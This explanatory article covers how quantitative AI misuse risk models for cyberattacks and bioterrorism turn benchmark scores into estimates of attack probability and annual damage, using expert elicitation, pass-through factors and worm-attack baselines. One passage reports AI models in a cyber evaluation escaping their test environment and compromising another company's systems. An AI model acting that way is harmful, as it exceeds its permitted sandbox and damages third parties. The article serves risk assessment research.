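# How quantitative AI misuse risk models convert test performance into real-world risk

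## How a test score enters a risk estimate

Quantitative models of AI misuse estimate how much harm people could do with the help of an AI system, as a probability or an expected loss per year. The published models deal mostly with cyberattacks and biological attacks, two fields in which AI developers already test their systems for dangerous skills. Many of those tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known scoring. To use a benchmark score, the builders of a risk model have to convert it into a different kind of number, such as the chance that a real attack works or the number of people able to attempt one.

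Cybench is a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot study from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to consider a criminal group that attacks a large company using an AI model able to solve every Cybench task. The experts estimated how likely the group was to succeed at one step of the attack, developing and deploying its malware. Their estimates were 40–65%, compared with 25% for the same group without AI. Unlike the benchmark score of 100%, these figures depend on judgement about everything the benchmark leaves out.

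### What a score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) describe what test scores leave out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots). They divide risk assessment into the standard three parts of identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Choosing a benchmark identifies a hazard. The score then provides part of the frequency estimate by measuring how reliably the AI model does the task when asked.

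The frequency of attacks also depends on whether attackers use the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think adoption is more likely if the tool cuts the cost of operations that attackers already run, lets them hit many victims at once, works for people with little skill, or helps them get past existing defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are and what they want, whether the technique is new to defenders, and how many more attackers it brings in.

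Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. AI models can write fluent fraudulent emails for novices at almost no cost. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, rose until March 2023 and then fell sharply, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. If the supply of web addresses affects the total that much, writing the emails was probably never the main constraint. A phishing attack also requires infrastructure and expertise, so a high score on one step is weak evidence about the whole attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that slow adoption of AI could explain the same figures.

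Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own test of 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an operation. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the requests and got between 33% and 55% right. The researchers rated the risk as moderate, although the capability figures alone look worrying, because the help sped up known techniques without opening them to complete novices or allowing attacks on a much larger scale.

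That rating concerned AI models of 2024, and it was itself a judgement. The argument establishes that a score is not a probability of success, but not how much the two differ or which is higher. A benchmark run uses one scaffold (the software that lets an AI model use tools and work in steps), and attackers may build a better one, in which case the score is too low. The gap is also not always large enough to protect anyone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that AI models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

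### The risk equation

To bring the missing parts back in, modellers give each of them its own place in a product. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four inputs, or risk factors:

annual risk = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Success usually takes several steps. The probability of each step is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier ones, and the step probabilities multiply:

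probability of success = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If an attacker has several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of the routes' chances of failing.

In an example with invented numbers, 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year. An attempt gets past the phishing stage 40% of the time, the malware then works 25% of the time, and the group then reaches its goal 20% of the time, so 2% of attempts succeed. If each success causes a $5 million loss, the expected loss is 50 × 4 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. If AI raises only the malware success rate, from 25% to 40%, then 3.2% of attempts succeed and the expected loss rises to $32 million a year.

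The $20 million is the baseline, the value when attackers get no useful help from AI. A single risk factor also has a baseline, such as the 25% for malware. Uplift is the change from the baseline when attackers have the AI model, and it can be a difference or a ratio. For example, the malware step went up by 15 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.6. In a pure product, the total changes by the same ratio, so the annual loss is also 1.6 times what it was. Marginal risk is the difference in the total, here $12 million a year. It measures what the AI model adds to the tools that attackers already have.

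Because ratios multiply, modest help at several steps can have a large combined effect. A factor of 1.6 on each of the three steps would multiply the total by 4.1. The simple product can also be too low, because Murray and colleagues do not link the number of actors to the probability of success in their calculation. They acknowledge that more people would probably try if attacks worked more often.

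Risk estimates also depend on the baseline. SaferAI's cyber models start from negligible or no use of AI. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a baseline in which AI stops improving, so it includes whatever help attackers already had from AI in 2025. A tripling of risk therefore means something different in each model. In biology, even a rough baseline is hard to set. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts pointed to uncertain data, results that vary with place and environment, and the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work.

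Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values, and repeating the process many times. The result is a distribution of annual risk, which gives a median and a range.

### Where the conversion sits

A translation factor is any number, curve or rule that converts a test result into the value of a risk factor. It can appear in four places, and its location determines how much of the conversion an outsider can inspect.

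In SaferAI's pilot, the test score informs the estimate for one attack step, the malware step. Experts looked at a Cybench task, assumed that it was the hardest one the AI model could solve, and estimated the probability that the step would succeed. Repeating this with harder tasks produced a curve relating benchmark level to probability of success. This method is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates, with ranges, from people who know the field. The experts estimated alone, discussed their answers and revised them, and the researchers then averaged the results.

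The translation factor can also apply to a quantity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ask how many actors would mount a given kind of attack if they had an AI model of a given level, how often they would try, and how much damage each success would do. Unlike a probability, the number of attackers is not capped at one. The nine experts in the study disagreed much more about the quantities than about the probabilities.

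Some researchers ask for estimates of the whole outcome without breaking it into factors. Halstead and Righetti's risk model has separate factors, but they also asked their respondents directly how likely a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage would be, and how much damage to expect in total, in case the model's structure was wrong.

Breaking an attack into small steps makes estimation easier and shows where the risk comes from, as Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology. But any fixed list of steps misses some routes that an expert would have considered when judging the outcome as a whole. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, in which case the combined figure describes no coherent attack. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a standard textbook in favour of the finer breakdown, but acknowledges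 that the supporting studies date from 1988 to 1996 and may not apply to AI risk.

Finally, the conversion can take place before the risk model begins, when someone judges that an AI model has reached a capability threshold. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) defines one such threshold by the result of a hypothetical human uplift trial, an experiment that compares how people with and without an AI model perform on the same task. In this hypothetical trial, AI enables 10 percentage points more science graduates to complete a virology task in a laboratory. The risk calculation starts from that assumed result. Someone must separately judge whether a particular AI model would produce it, using benchmark scores and whatever other evidence exists.

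This can leave the most important step outside the model. Halstead and Righetti's threshold is met when AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop a very powerful class of exploit. They estimate that crossing it would plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage. In 2026 they considered whether Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with much stronger exploit-writing skills than earlier models, met the threshold. They did not think it did, because no version without strong safeguards was public, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would. They had not examined the model's exploit skills in depth, and their equation could not determine whether those skills were strong enough to meet the threshold.

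Righetti's model also includes a factor for operational success, which accounts for people who could do the laboratory work under trial conditions but would fail or get caught in a real attempt. This factor is closer than anything in the cyber models above to an explicit reduction for the difference between test and real-world performance.

### Pass-through and discount

Modellers rarely state how much of the test performance they expect attackers to lose. Comparing their models therefore takes a common measure, and the one defined here is not theirs. Let p0 be the baseline probability of success, p1 the probability with AI, and b the test score as a fraction between 0 and 1. The pass-through is

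k = (p1 − p0) / ((1 − p0) × b)

and the discount is 1 − k.

An attacker without AI fails with probability 1 − p0, and AI can help only by preventing some of those failures. If the test score held in reality, AI would prevent a share b of them. In the risk model, AI prevents a share (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0). Dividing this share by b gives the pass-through, which is 1 if the test performance carries over in full and 0 if the AI model makes no difference.

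In the pilot's malware step, 25 of 100 attempts succeed without AI and 75 fail. An AI model that solves all of Cybench has b = 1, so full transfer would turn all 75 failures into successes. At the lower estimate, 40% of attempts succeed with AI, so it turns 15 of the 75 failures into successes, k is 0.20 and the discount is 0.80. At the upper estimate of 65%, it turns 40 failures into successes, so k is 0.53 and the discount is 0.47. The pilot's range thus implies that about half to four fifths of the benchmark performance does not carry over to real use.

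The pass-through depends somewhat on the choice of b. Four of Cybench's 40 tasks took human teams longer than the hardest one the experts saw, so one could argue for b = 0.9, which gives a pass-through of 0.22 to 0.59. For the AI models available at the time, the experts' figure was 30–35%. Those models reliably solved at least 11 of the 40 tasks, and setting b at 11/40 gives a pass-through of 0.24 to 0.48. This is close to the range at full marks, as if the experts had applied roughly the same discount at both levels. The match is loose because the experts judged from the hardest task solved, not the share solved.

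Pass-through works only for probabilities. A rise in the number of attackers doesn't remove any failures, so changes in quantities have to be expressed as a ratio to the baseline instead. The value of k can exceed 1 if attackers get more out of an AI model than the benchmark run did.

It might seem simpler to multiply the score by one minus the discount and call the result the attacker's probability of success. With a perfect score and a discount of 0.80, that rule gives 20% for the malware step, which is less than the 25% the same group manages with no AI at all. A group in that position would put the AI model aside and go back to its old methods. The mistake lies in treating the benchmark score as the attacker's whole ability, when the attacker brings skills of their own and AI adds to them. The discount therefore belongs on the uplift:

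p1 = p0 + k × b × (1 − p0)

With k at 0.20 and b at 1, this gives the experts' 40%, and the result cannot fall below the baseline unless k is negative. People with an AI model can do worse than people without one if, for example, they trust wrong answers or lose weeks on bad advice. If a human uplift trial found this, k would be negative, and a modeller would have good reason to use the negative value.

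## Cyber attack chains: experts assign a success probability to each benchmark level

### The pilot: five tasks and one attack step

SaferAI's estimates for the malware step come from a two-hour online workshop, which the organisation reported in March 2025. Murray and colleagues invited twenty people who know both cybersecurity and AI, from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. Seven of them answered every question, but conversations after the workshop showed that two had misread what was asked, so Murray and colleagues removed their answers and based the result on the other five.

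The workshop used Cybench's first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve a task. AI models that fail tasks with short first solve times rarely solve those with long ones, so the measure roughly orders tasks by difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five malware-related tasks with first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one the AI model could solve. They had only 15 minutes per task, including discussion. The baseline of 25% came from professional forecasters in another study.

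The experts worked in two separate groups. The table shows the average of each group's revised estimates, calculated from the five experts' answers.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 26% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% |
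| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the five experts answered 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. None of these answers falls within the 40–65% range that Murray and colleagues published for an AI model that solves all of Cybench. The range seems to express uncertainty about the average answer, 58%. It implies a pass-through of 0.20 to 0.53. The two lowest answers imply about 0.17, meaning attackers would lose about five sixths of the test performance, and the other three imply 0.60 to 0.67, a loss of 33–40%.

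The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas making malware means handling many connected problems at once. It also thought that few criminals know how to build good tools around an AI model. One expert in group B said they could not solve the 244-minute task within four hours, but still put the criminals' chances at only 33%. For the last task, the same expert gave more weight to whether it resembled a real network than to how hard it was.

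First solve time is also a noisy scale. Group A thought an AI model that could solve the 123-minute task would be slightly less useful than one that could only solve tasks up to the 42-minute one. One member explained that the longer task was more tedious and needed less creativity. Some participants felt pulled to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Participants also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether solving a task once in several attempts counted as solving it, and they made different assumptions because the answers weren't fixed.

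### Nine scenarios and their baselines

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues extended the method from one step to whole attacks and set many of these details in advance. They built nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. The attacker types come from the research organisation RAND's scale, which runs from OC1 (amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of leading states).

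| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Smaller firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altered invoices |
| OC2 | Smaller organisations with valuable data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| OC2 | Smaller firms | Phishing to steal passwords for resale |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Smaller firms | Ransomware |
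| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Defence and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. A tactic becomes a step in the risk model only if failing at it would stop the attack. In the ransomware scenarios, for example, Murray and colleagues leave out persistence (keeping access after a restart) because attackers in a hurry can do without it. They also leave out defence evasion, because an attacker who is caught has already failed at some other step.

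Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller firms. Murray and colleagues had an AI model simulate the experts for the other eight. In the ransomware scenario, a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources breaks in through a weakness in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The firm has 75 to 250 employees and basic security.

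To estimate the baseline number of such groups, Murray and colleagues start with an estimated 700 affiliates, the criminals and gangs who use ransomware supplied by larger operators, and count 200 of them as ten-person groups. They assume that 40% of these groups attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

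Murray and colleagues settled on 200 attempted attacks per group per year. The estimates were 150 based on a group's workload, 350 based on figures for past victims and convictions, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group motivated. The two higher estimates depend on an assumed success rate of about 10%, so the number of attempts is not fully independent of the probability of success it is multiplied by.

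The attack succeeds technically in 6.4% of attempts. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom of about $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per success. With 10 groups each making 200 attempts a year, and a loss of roughly $0.8 million per success, the baseline loss is $102 million a year.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review catches errors by giving a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This supports the baselines, although only one person took the test. The estimates with AI can't be tested this way, because nobody knows the right values.

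### From benchmark level to risk factor

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected most because they consist of multiple-choice questions or use an AI model as the examiner. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In its tasks, an AI model must detect, exploit or patch a flaw. Murray and colleagues used the detection tasks, which are the hardest.

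Each risk factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. The table lists the six probabilities that Murray and colleagues re-estimated in the ransomware scenario. The values at full marks are the most likely values according to the simulated experts, and the pass-through is calculated from them with b = 1.

| Step | Benchmark | Baseline | Value at full marks | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | 60% | 77% | 0.41 |
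| Execution (running malicious code) | BountyBench | 50% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | BountyBench | 70% | 82% | 0.41 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other computers) | Cybench | 65% | 71% | 0.18 |
| Impact (encrypting the victim's systems) | Cybench | 80% | 84% | 0.21 |
| Extortion (getting the victim to pay) | Cybench | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The technical steps have a pass-through of about 0.2 to 0.4, which overlaps with the lower part of the pilot's published range. The values differ partly because some steps match their benchmark better than others. Several BountyBench tasks involve breaking into public web services, which is the initial access step. Neither benchmark fits lateral movement well, but Murray and colleagues chose Cybench for that step because a few of its tasks involve more than one server. The risk model also uses BountyBench to estimate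 the number of groups and attempts, and Cybench to estimate the recovery cost and the ransom.

Murray and colleagues needed to order the tasks by difficulty so they could ask about levels of capability. Cybench has first solve times, but BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so they had an AI model rank the BountyBench tasks in four ways: scoring each task's difficulty, estimating how long a human would need, repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly removing the hardest. They combined the four rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each position, and compared part of the result with an expert's ranking.

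As in the pilot, each level stands for the hardest task that an AI model can solve. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define this to mean that the model solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but mostly fails at harder ones. They also encourage experts to consider what else such a model could do, so the task serves as a sign of general ability.

This rule ignores some real capability. An AI model gets no credit for a task it solves half the time, but an attacker who uses it for five independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts on a victim's network can raise an alarm, though, so reliability matters more there than in work attackers do on their own computers.

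Real AI models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which solved five detection tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. To convert this result into a single level, they added the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated task 14 as the hardest one solved. The experts' estimates for this level therefore apply to an AI model that solves all 14 of the easiest tasks. Codex solved only two of these, plus three much harder tasks. It also had three attempts at each task, which makes the result look more reliable than it was.

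Human experts saw only five tasks from each benchmark, which makes the scale coarser still. On BountyBench, where the cut-off is task 14, Murray and colleagues rank the nearest task the experts had seen 13th in one place and 16th in another. If it is 16th, it lies above the cut-off, and the next easier task the experts had seen is 3rd. On Cybench, Murray and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could solve roughly the first 20 of 42 tasks (the original 40 and two later additions). The experts had seen only the tasks ranked 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 is placed at the level of task 11, which has a first solve time of 11 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for task 20. The estimate doesn't change until an AI model reaches task 24.

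### Combining the experts' answers

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The ransomware scenario has ten risk factors that depend on a benchmark, and each has five levels, so every expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) led an online discussion before the experts revised their estimates.

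The step probabilities multiply as in the basic risk equation, with each one conditional on the benchmark level and the previous step:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where B is the benchmark level and each s is the success of one step. Murray and colleagues argue that the previous step can stand in for all the earlier ones, because the attack fails unless every step succeeds. This is true if nobody can complete a step without having completed the earlier ones. However, they also allow the steps to happen in a different order from the list, and then the formula is only approximate.

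Each probability covers every use of a tactic during an attack. An intruder may move from one computer to another several times, for example, and the later moves are often easier because the intruder can reuse what worked before. The experts had to combine these differences into one estimate in their heads. Murray and colleagues accept that this makes the estimates harder to give and perhaps worse.

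They then turned each expert's answer into a distribution. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of attempts they used the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b, and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The mean differs from the best guess when the range is lopsided. With a best guess of 200 attempts and limits of 75 and 500, the mean is 229. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 increases the mean to 313. An expert who sets a higher upper limit out of uncertainty therefore raises the expected loss without changing their best guess.

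In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random and use that person's estimates for every risk factor. This preserves the correlation between an expert's answers, since someone who thinks AI is very useful at one step may well think so at the others. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step a 40% chance of success while another gives each 80%. Using one expert at a time gives probabilities of 6.4% and 51.2% for the whole attack, which average 28.8%. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 60% per step and 21.6% for the whole attack, so the simulation's method produces a result one third higher from the same answers.

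### Assumptions that change the conversion

Several other choices work like translation factors, although nobody estimated them as such. The most important is the assumption that attackers have full access to the AI model's capabilities. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues split the malware step into the chance of getting access and the chance of success given access, and asked experts only about the second. In the nine-scenario study, they left out access because people could still get past the safeguards of the best AI models. They also estimated the added risk as if every attacker in the scenario made full use of AI, which leaves out adoption, a factor Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider very important.

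Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability of access. It matters where that number goes. If it multiplied the whole risk, attackers without access would cause no harm, when in fact they would go on attacking as before. If a is the share of attackers with full access, the average probability of success for a step is

a × (probability with AI) + (1 − a) × baseline

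In the pilot's malware step, the lower estimate with AI is 40%. If only half the groups have access, the average is 32.5%, and the pass-through falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The pass-through is proportional to the share of groups with access, so setting that share to 1 gives the highest possible value.

To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not re-estimate probabilities with a baseline of at least 85%, so those steps have a pass-through of zero, whatever the AI model can do. In the ransomware scenario, four steps stay at their baselines: finding the important systems, gathering the data, staying in contact with the malware, and copying the data out. The effect on each one is small, because a step that starts at 85% can improve by a factor of 1.18 at most. The five technical steps in the table multiply to 10.9% at baseline and the whole chain to 6.4%, so the four fixed steps multiply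 to about 59%. Even if AI made the other five steps certain, the estimated success rate could not exceed about 59%. The rule could therefore make the estimate too low by a factor of up to 1.7, but only for an AI model that makes every step nearly certain.

Murray and colleagues fix the success probability of reconnaissance and tool preparation at 100%, reasoning that an attack that fails there never starts. AI can still improve this preparation, but they expect the improvement to show up in later steps, so the experts have to remember to include it in their estimates for those steps.

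The benchmarks also stand in for skills they don't test. All the risk factors in the nine scenarios depend on Cybench or BountyBench, including those in the phishing scenarios, where much of the attack consists of deceiving people. In the ransomware scenario, Cybench informs the extortion step because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and stronger encryption might put more pressure on the victim. Murray and colleagues doubt that either benchmark has much to do with the size of the ransom.

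In the workshop, many of the human experts found it hard to draw conclusions about extortion from a technical task. Some pointed out that coding and negotiating skills used to improve together in AI models, because both came from the same general training, and that newer training methods have weakened this link. Others thought that company policy and professional negotiators decide whether a victim pays. The number of attackers was also hard to estimate from the benchmark. Some participants said that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted, and that the LockBit group asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. A model's ability to solve harder BountyBench tasks would not help newcomers get accepted.

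An attack counts as a failure unless every step succeeds. But a group that steals data and can't encrypt the victim's systems may still demand money, as the ransomware group Cl0p increasingly does. The scenario leaves out that harm and any increase in it due to AI. Murray and colleagues also keep the victims' defences fixed, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders do respond, the estimates with AI are too high. These assumptions bias the estimates in opposite directions, and without knowing the size of each bias, it is unclear whether the overall discount is too large or too small.

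### What happens at saturation

A benchmark is saturated when an AI model solves essentially every task in it, so the score can no longer measure progress. Murray and colleagues therefore choose only unsaturated benchmarks, but these may become saturated soon after the experts make their estimates. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 12.5% of Cybench. In early 2025 the best AI models solved about 20%, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. If scores kept rising at the average rate from February to October 2025, they would reach 100% in about August 2026.

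The experts' curve stops at the hardest task they considered. Any AI model that solves this task gets the same probability, even if it could solve much harder ones. In the pilot, the estimate would stay at 40–65%. If a much stronger AI model raised the criminals' chances to 85%, the true pass-through would be 0.80, but the risk model would still use 0.20 to 0.53.

The question also means something different for the hardest task. For an easier task, the experts imagine an AI model that can solve it but nothing harder. The hardest BountyBench task in the nine-scenario study is also the hardest in the whole benchmark, so the benchmark sets no upper limit on the imagined model's ability. One expert may picture a model that barely solves the task, and another may picture one far better than any human hacker. Their answers then differ even if they agree about how test performance carries over to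 real attacks.

A full score can also overstate an AI model's hacking skills. Murray and colleagues note that a model can saturate a benchmark because it was trained on the benchmark's own tasks. A model that has learned the answers would then receive the experts' estimate for a model with general hacking skills.

The two benchmarks are also unlikely to saturate at the same time. In October 2025, Murray and colleagues reported top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Once Cybench is saturated, the estimates for lateral movement, encryption, extortion, recovery costs and ransoms stop changing, while those for initial access and the number of attackers can still rise. The results would then suggest that newer AI models help mainly with the early stages of an attack, even if they help equally with every stage.

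Adding harder benchmarks would extend the scale, but each new one needs its own conversion. If each risk factor depended on two benchmarks with five levels each, experts would have to consider 25 combinations per factor, and the ransomware scenario would require 250 estimates per person instead of 50. Murray and colleagues suggest reducing the number of estimates by using several benchmarks to estimate a few underlying skills, then linking the risk factors to those skills.

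More tests of the same kind would also not resolve the main disagreement in the pilot, since the two groups differed over what can be inferred about real attacks from competition tasks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such competitions won't help, and recommend tests closer to the step in question, such as human uplift trials. In the methodology paper, they list these trials as possible inputs, along with incident reports and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of an AI model. They stayed with benchmarks because trials and red-teaming are expensive and their results apply to one AI model that is soon out of date, while incident reports involving AI are still rare. Trials also require an AI model that already exists, whereas researchers can ask experts about a benchmark level that no AI model has reached yet.

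## Two other cyber models: computer worms and phishing

Murray and colleagues recommend human uplift trials as better evidence than benchmarks, but a trial can only test an AI model that already exists. Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem by starting their risk model from the assumed result of a hypothetical trial, in which access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an "elite exploit" with three months of full-time work.

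An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to take control of a computer. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit elite if it infects a computer without any action by the user, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives them at least administrator rights, and works on more than 10 million systems. These properties suit a worm, which is malware that spreads between computers by itself. The risk model covers only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, and only the economic damage they do.

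### Evidence that exploits are the bottleneck

The threshold makes sense only if the exploit is the hard part of building a worm. The main evidence that it is comes from 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of these, EternalBlue, was published on 14 April. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm on 12 May, and Russia used it in NotPetya on 27 June. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at $1–4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. They are also the only two attacks after 2008 in a dataset of 17 major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023.

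Prices and development time also suggest that elite exploits are much harder to make than programs that encrypt or wipe a victim's files. Those programs sell for about $1,000, while brokers pay $1–7 million for an elite exploit. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the EternalBlue exploit. If lone hackers could make elite exploits, there would be so many for sale that the price would collapse.

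The same history also gives evidence against the hypothesis. Anyone could download the leaked exploits, and lone hackers far outnumber states, yet states carried out both attacks. North Korea's version was full of errors. This suggests that turning an exploit into a worm is difficult too, at least in the few months before most users install the patch. Halstead and Righetti's rough estimates of the work behind WannaCry range from 3 to 25 person-months, which doesn't settle whether a lone hacker could have built it.

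The leak's effect on the two states is also unclear. Russia probably had elite exploits of its own and may have preferred to save them for espionage. In that case, the leak let Russia build a worm without using up its own exploits, but it could have built one anyway. Reviewers also told Halstead and Righetti that a worm might do comparable damage without an elite exploit, for example by combining several weaker ones. If so, AI could raise the risk before anyone reaches the threshold.

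### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, using the same RAND scale as SaferAI. For each class, they multiply the probability that its members are able to launch a worm (capability) by the probability that at least one of them would do so if able (willingness). The result, p, is the chance of an attack from that class within a year. The chance of an attack from any class is

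P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and multiplying it by the damage per attack gives the expected damage. The calculation stops at the first major attack of the year, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators, and either would change the odds of a second.

Capability has two parts, developing the exploit and doing everything else. The table shows the baseline values in per cent. Each cell lists the authors', experts' and superforecasters' medians, in that order.

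| Attacker (estimated number) | Can develop the exploit | Can do the other tasks | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist (about 1 million) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Lone professional (10,000–100,000) | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| Team of ten (100–1,000) | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| State-level, 100 people (10–50) | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
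| State-level, 1,000 people (about 5) | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

The lone professionals are the "moderately skilled" hackers that the threshold refers to. The authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster all thought it very likely that at least one such hacker would release a worm if able, although individual respondents disagreed widely. Lone hackers released worms regularly until about 2005, when email filters and automatic updates made it much harder.

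The estimates differ most for criminal teams, whose willingness Halstead and Righetti put at 4% and the median superforecaster put at 90%. Halstead and Righetti chose a low figure because a worm attracts more police attention than a gang can withstand. The gang behind the 2008 Conficker worm, for instance, infected about 10 million computers but never used them for a significant attack.

Multiplying the medians gives a rough baseline chance of a major worm attack in any year: 4% with the authors' values, 38% with the experts' and 26% with the superforecasters'. The figures are rough because a product of medians is not the median of the products. The highest is nine times the lowest, before accounting for any effect of AI. The historical rate is about 13% a year, based on two attacks between 2009 and 2025.

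Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage per attack themselves. WannaCry could have spread much further if a researcher had not found a way to switch it off after seven hours, and its Russian successor was designed to limit the damage to Ukraine. Three simple extrapolations to a worst case gave $25 billion, about $400 billion, and a range of $6 billion to $3 trillion. Scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's gave $85–193 billion.

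Because security has improved, Halstead and Righetti settled on a damage range of $10–150 billion for a worm today, although they lowered the bottom to $1 billion when they ran the survey answers through the risk model. They use the same damage per attack with and without AI, even though they think AI could help attackers avoid the kind of coding errors that limited WannaCry.

### What the trial result leaves open

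This design removes the problem that took up most of SaferAI's effort, which was estimating a criminal's chances of success from performance on competition puzzles. A trial directly measures how many people succeed, which is the kind of number the risk model uses. The threshold also can't saturate the way a benchmark does. The pass-through is 1 for the exploit step because the risk model uses the trial's success rate without adjustment. Righetti's bioterrorism model includes a factor for people who succeed in a trial but fail in a real attempt, and the worm equation has no equivalent.

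However, the assumed result determines only one number, the lone professionals' chance of developing an exploit. If it rises to 25% and everything else stays at the authors' baseline, they still have to complete the other tasks (8%), and at least one must be willing (85%), so their chance of an attack becomes 1.7%. The overall chance rises from 4.2% to 5.8%, a factor of 1.4. With damage of $10–150 billion per attack, that adds $0.2–2.4 billion a year in expected damage. With the superforecasters' values, the factor is only 1.05. With the experts' values, the overall chance doesn't change, because their median for a lone professional doing the other tasks rounds to zero.

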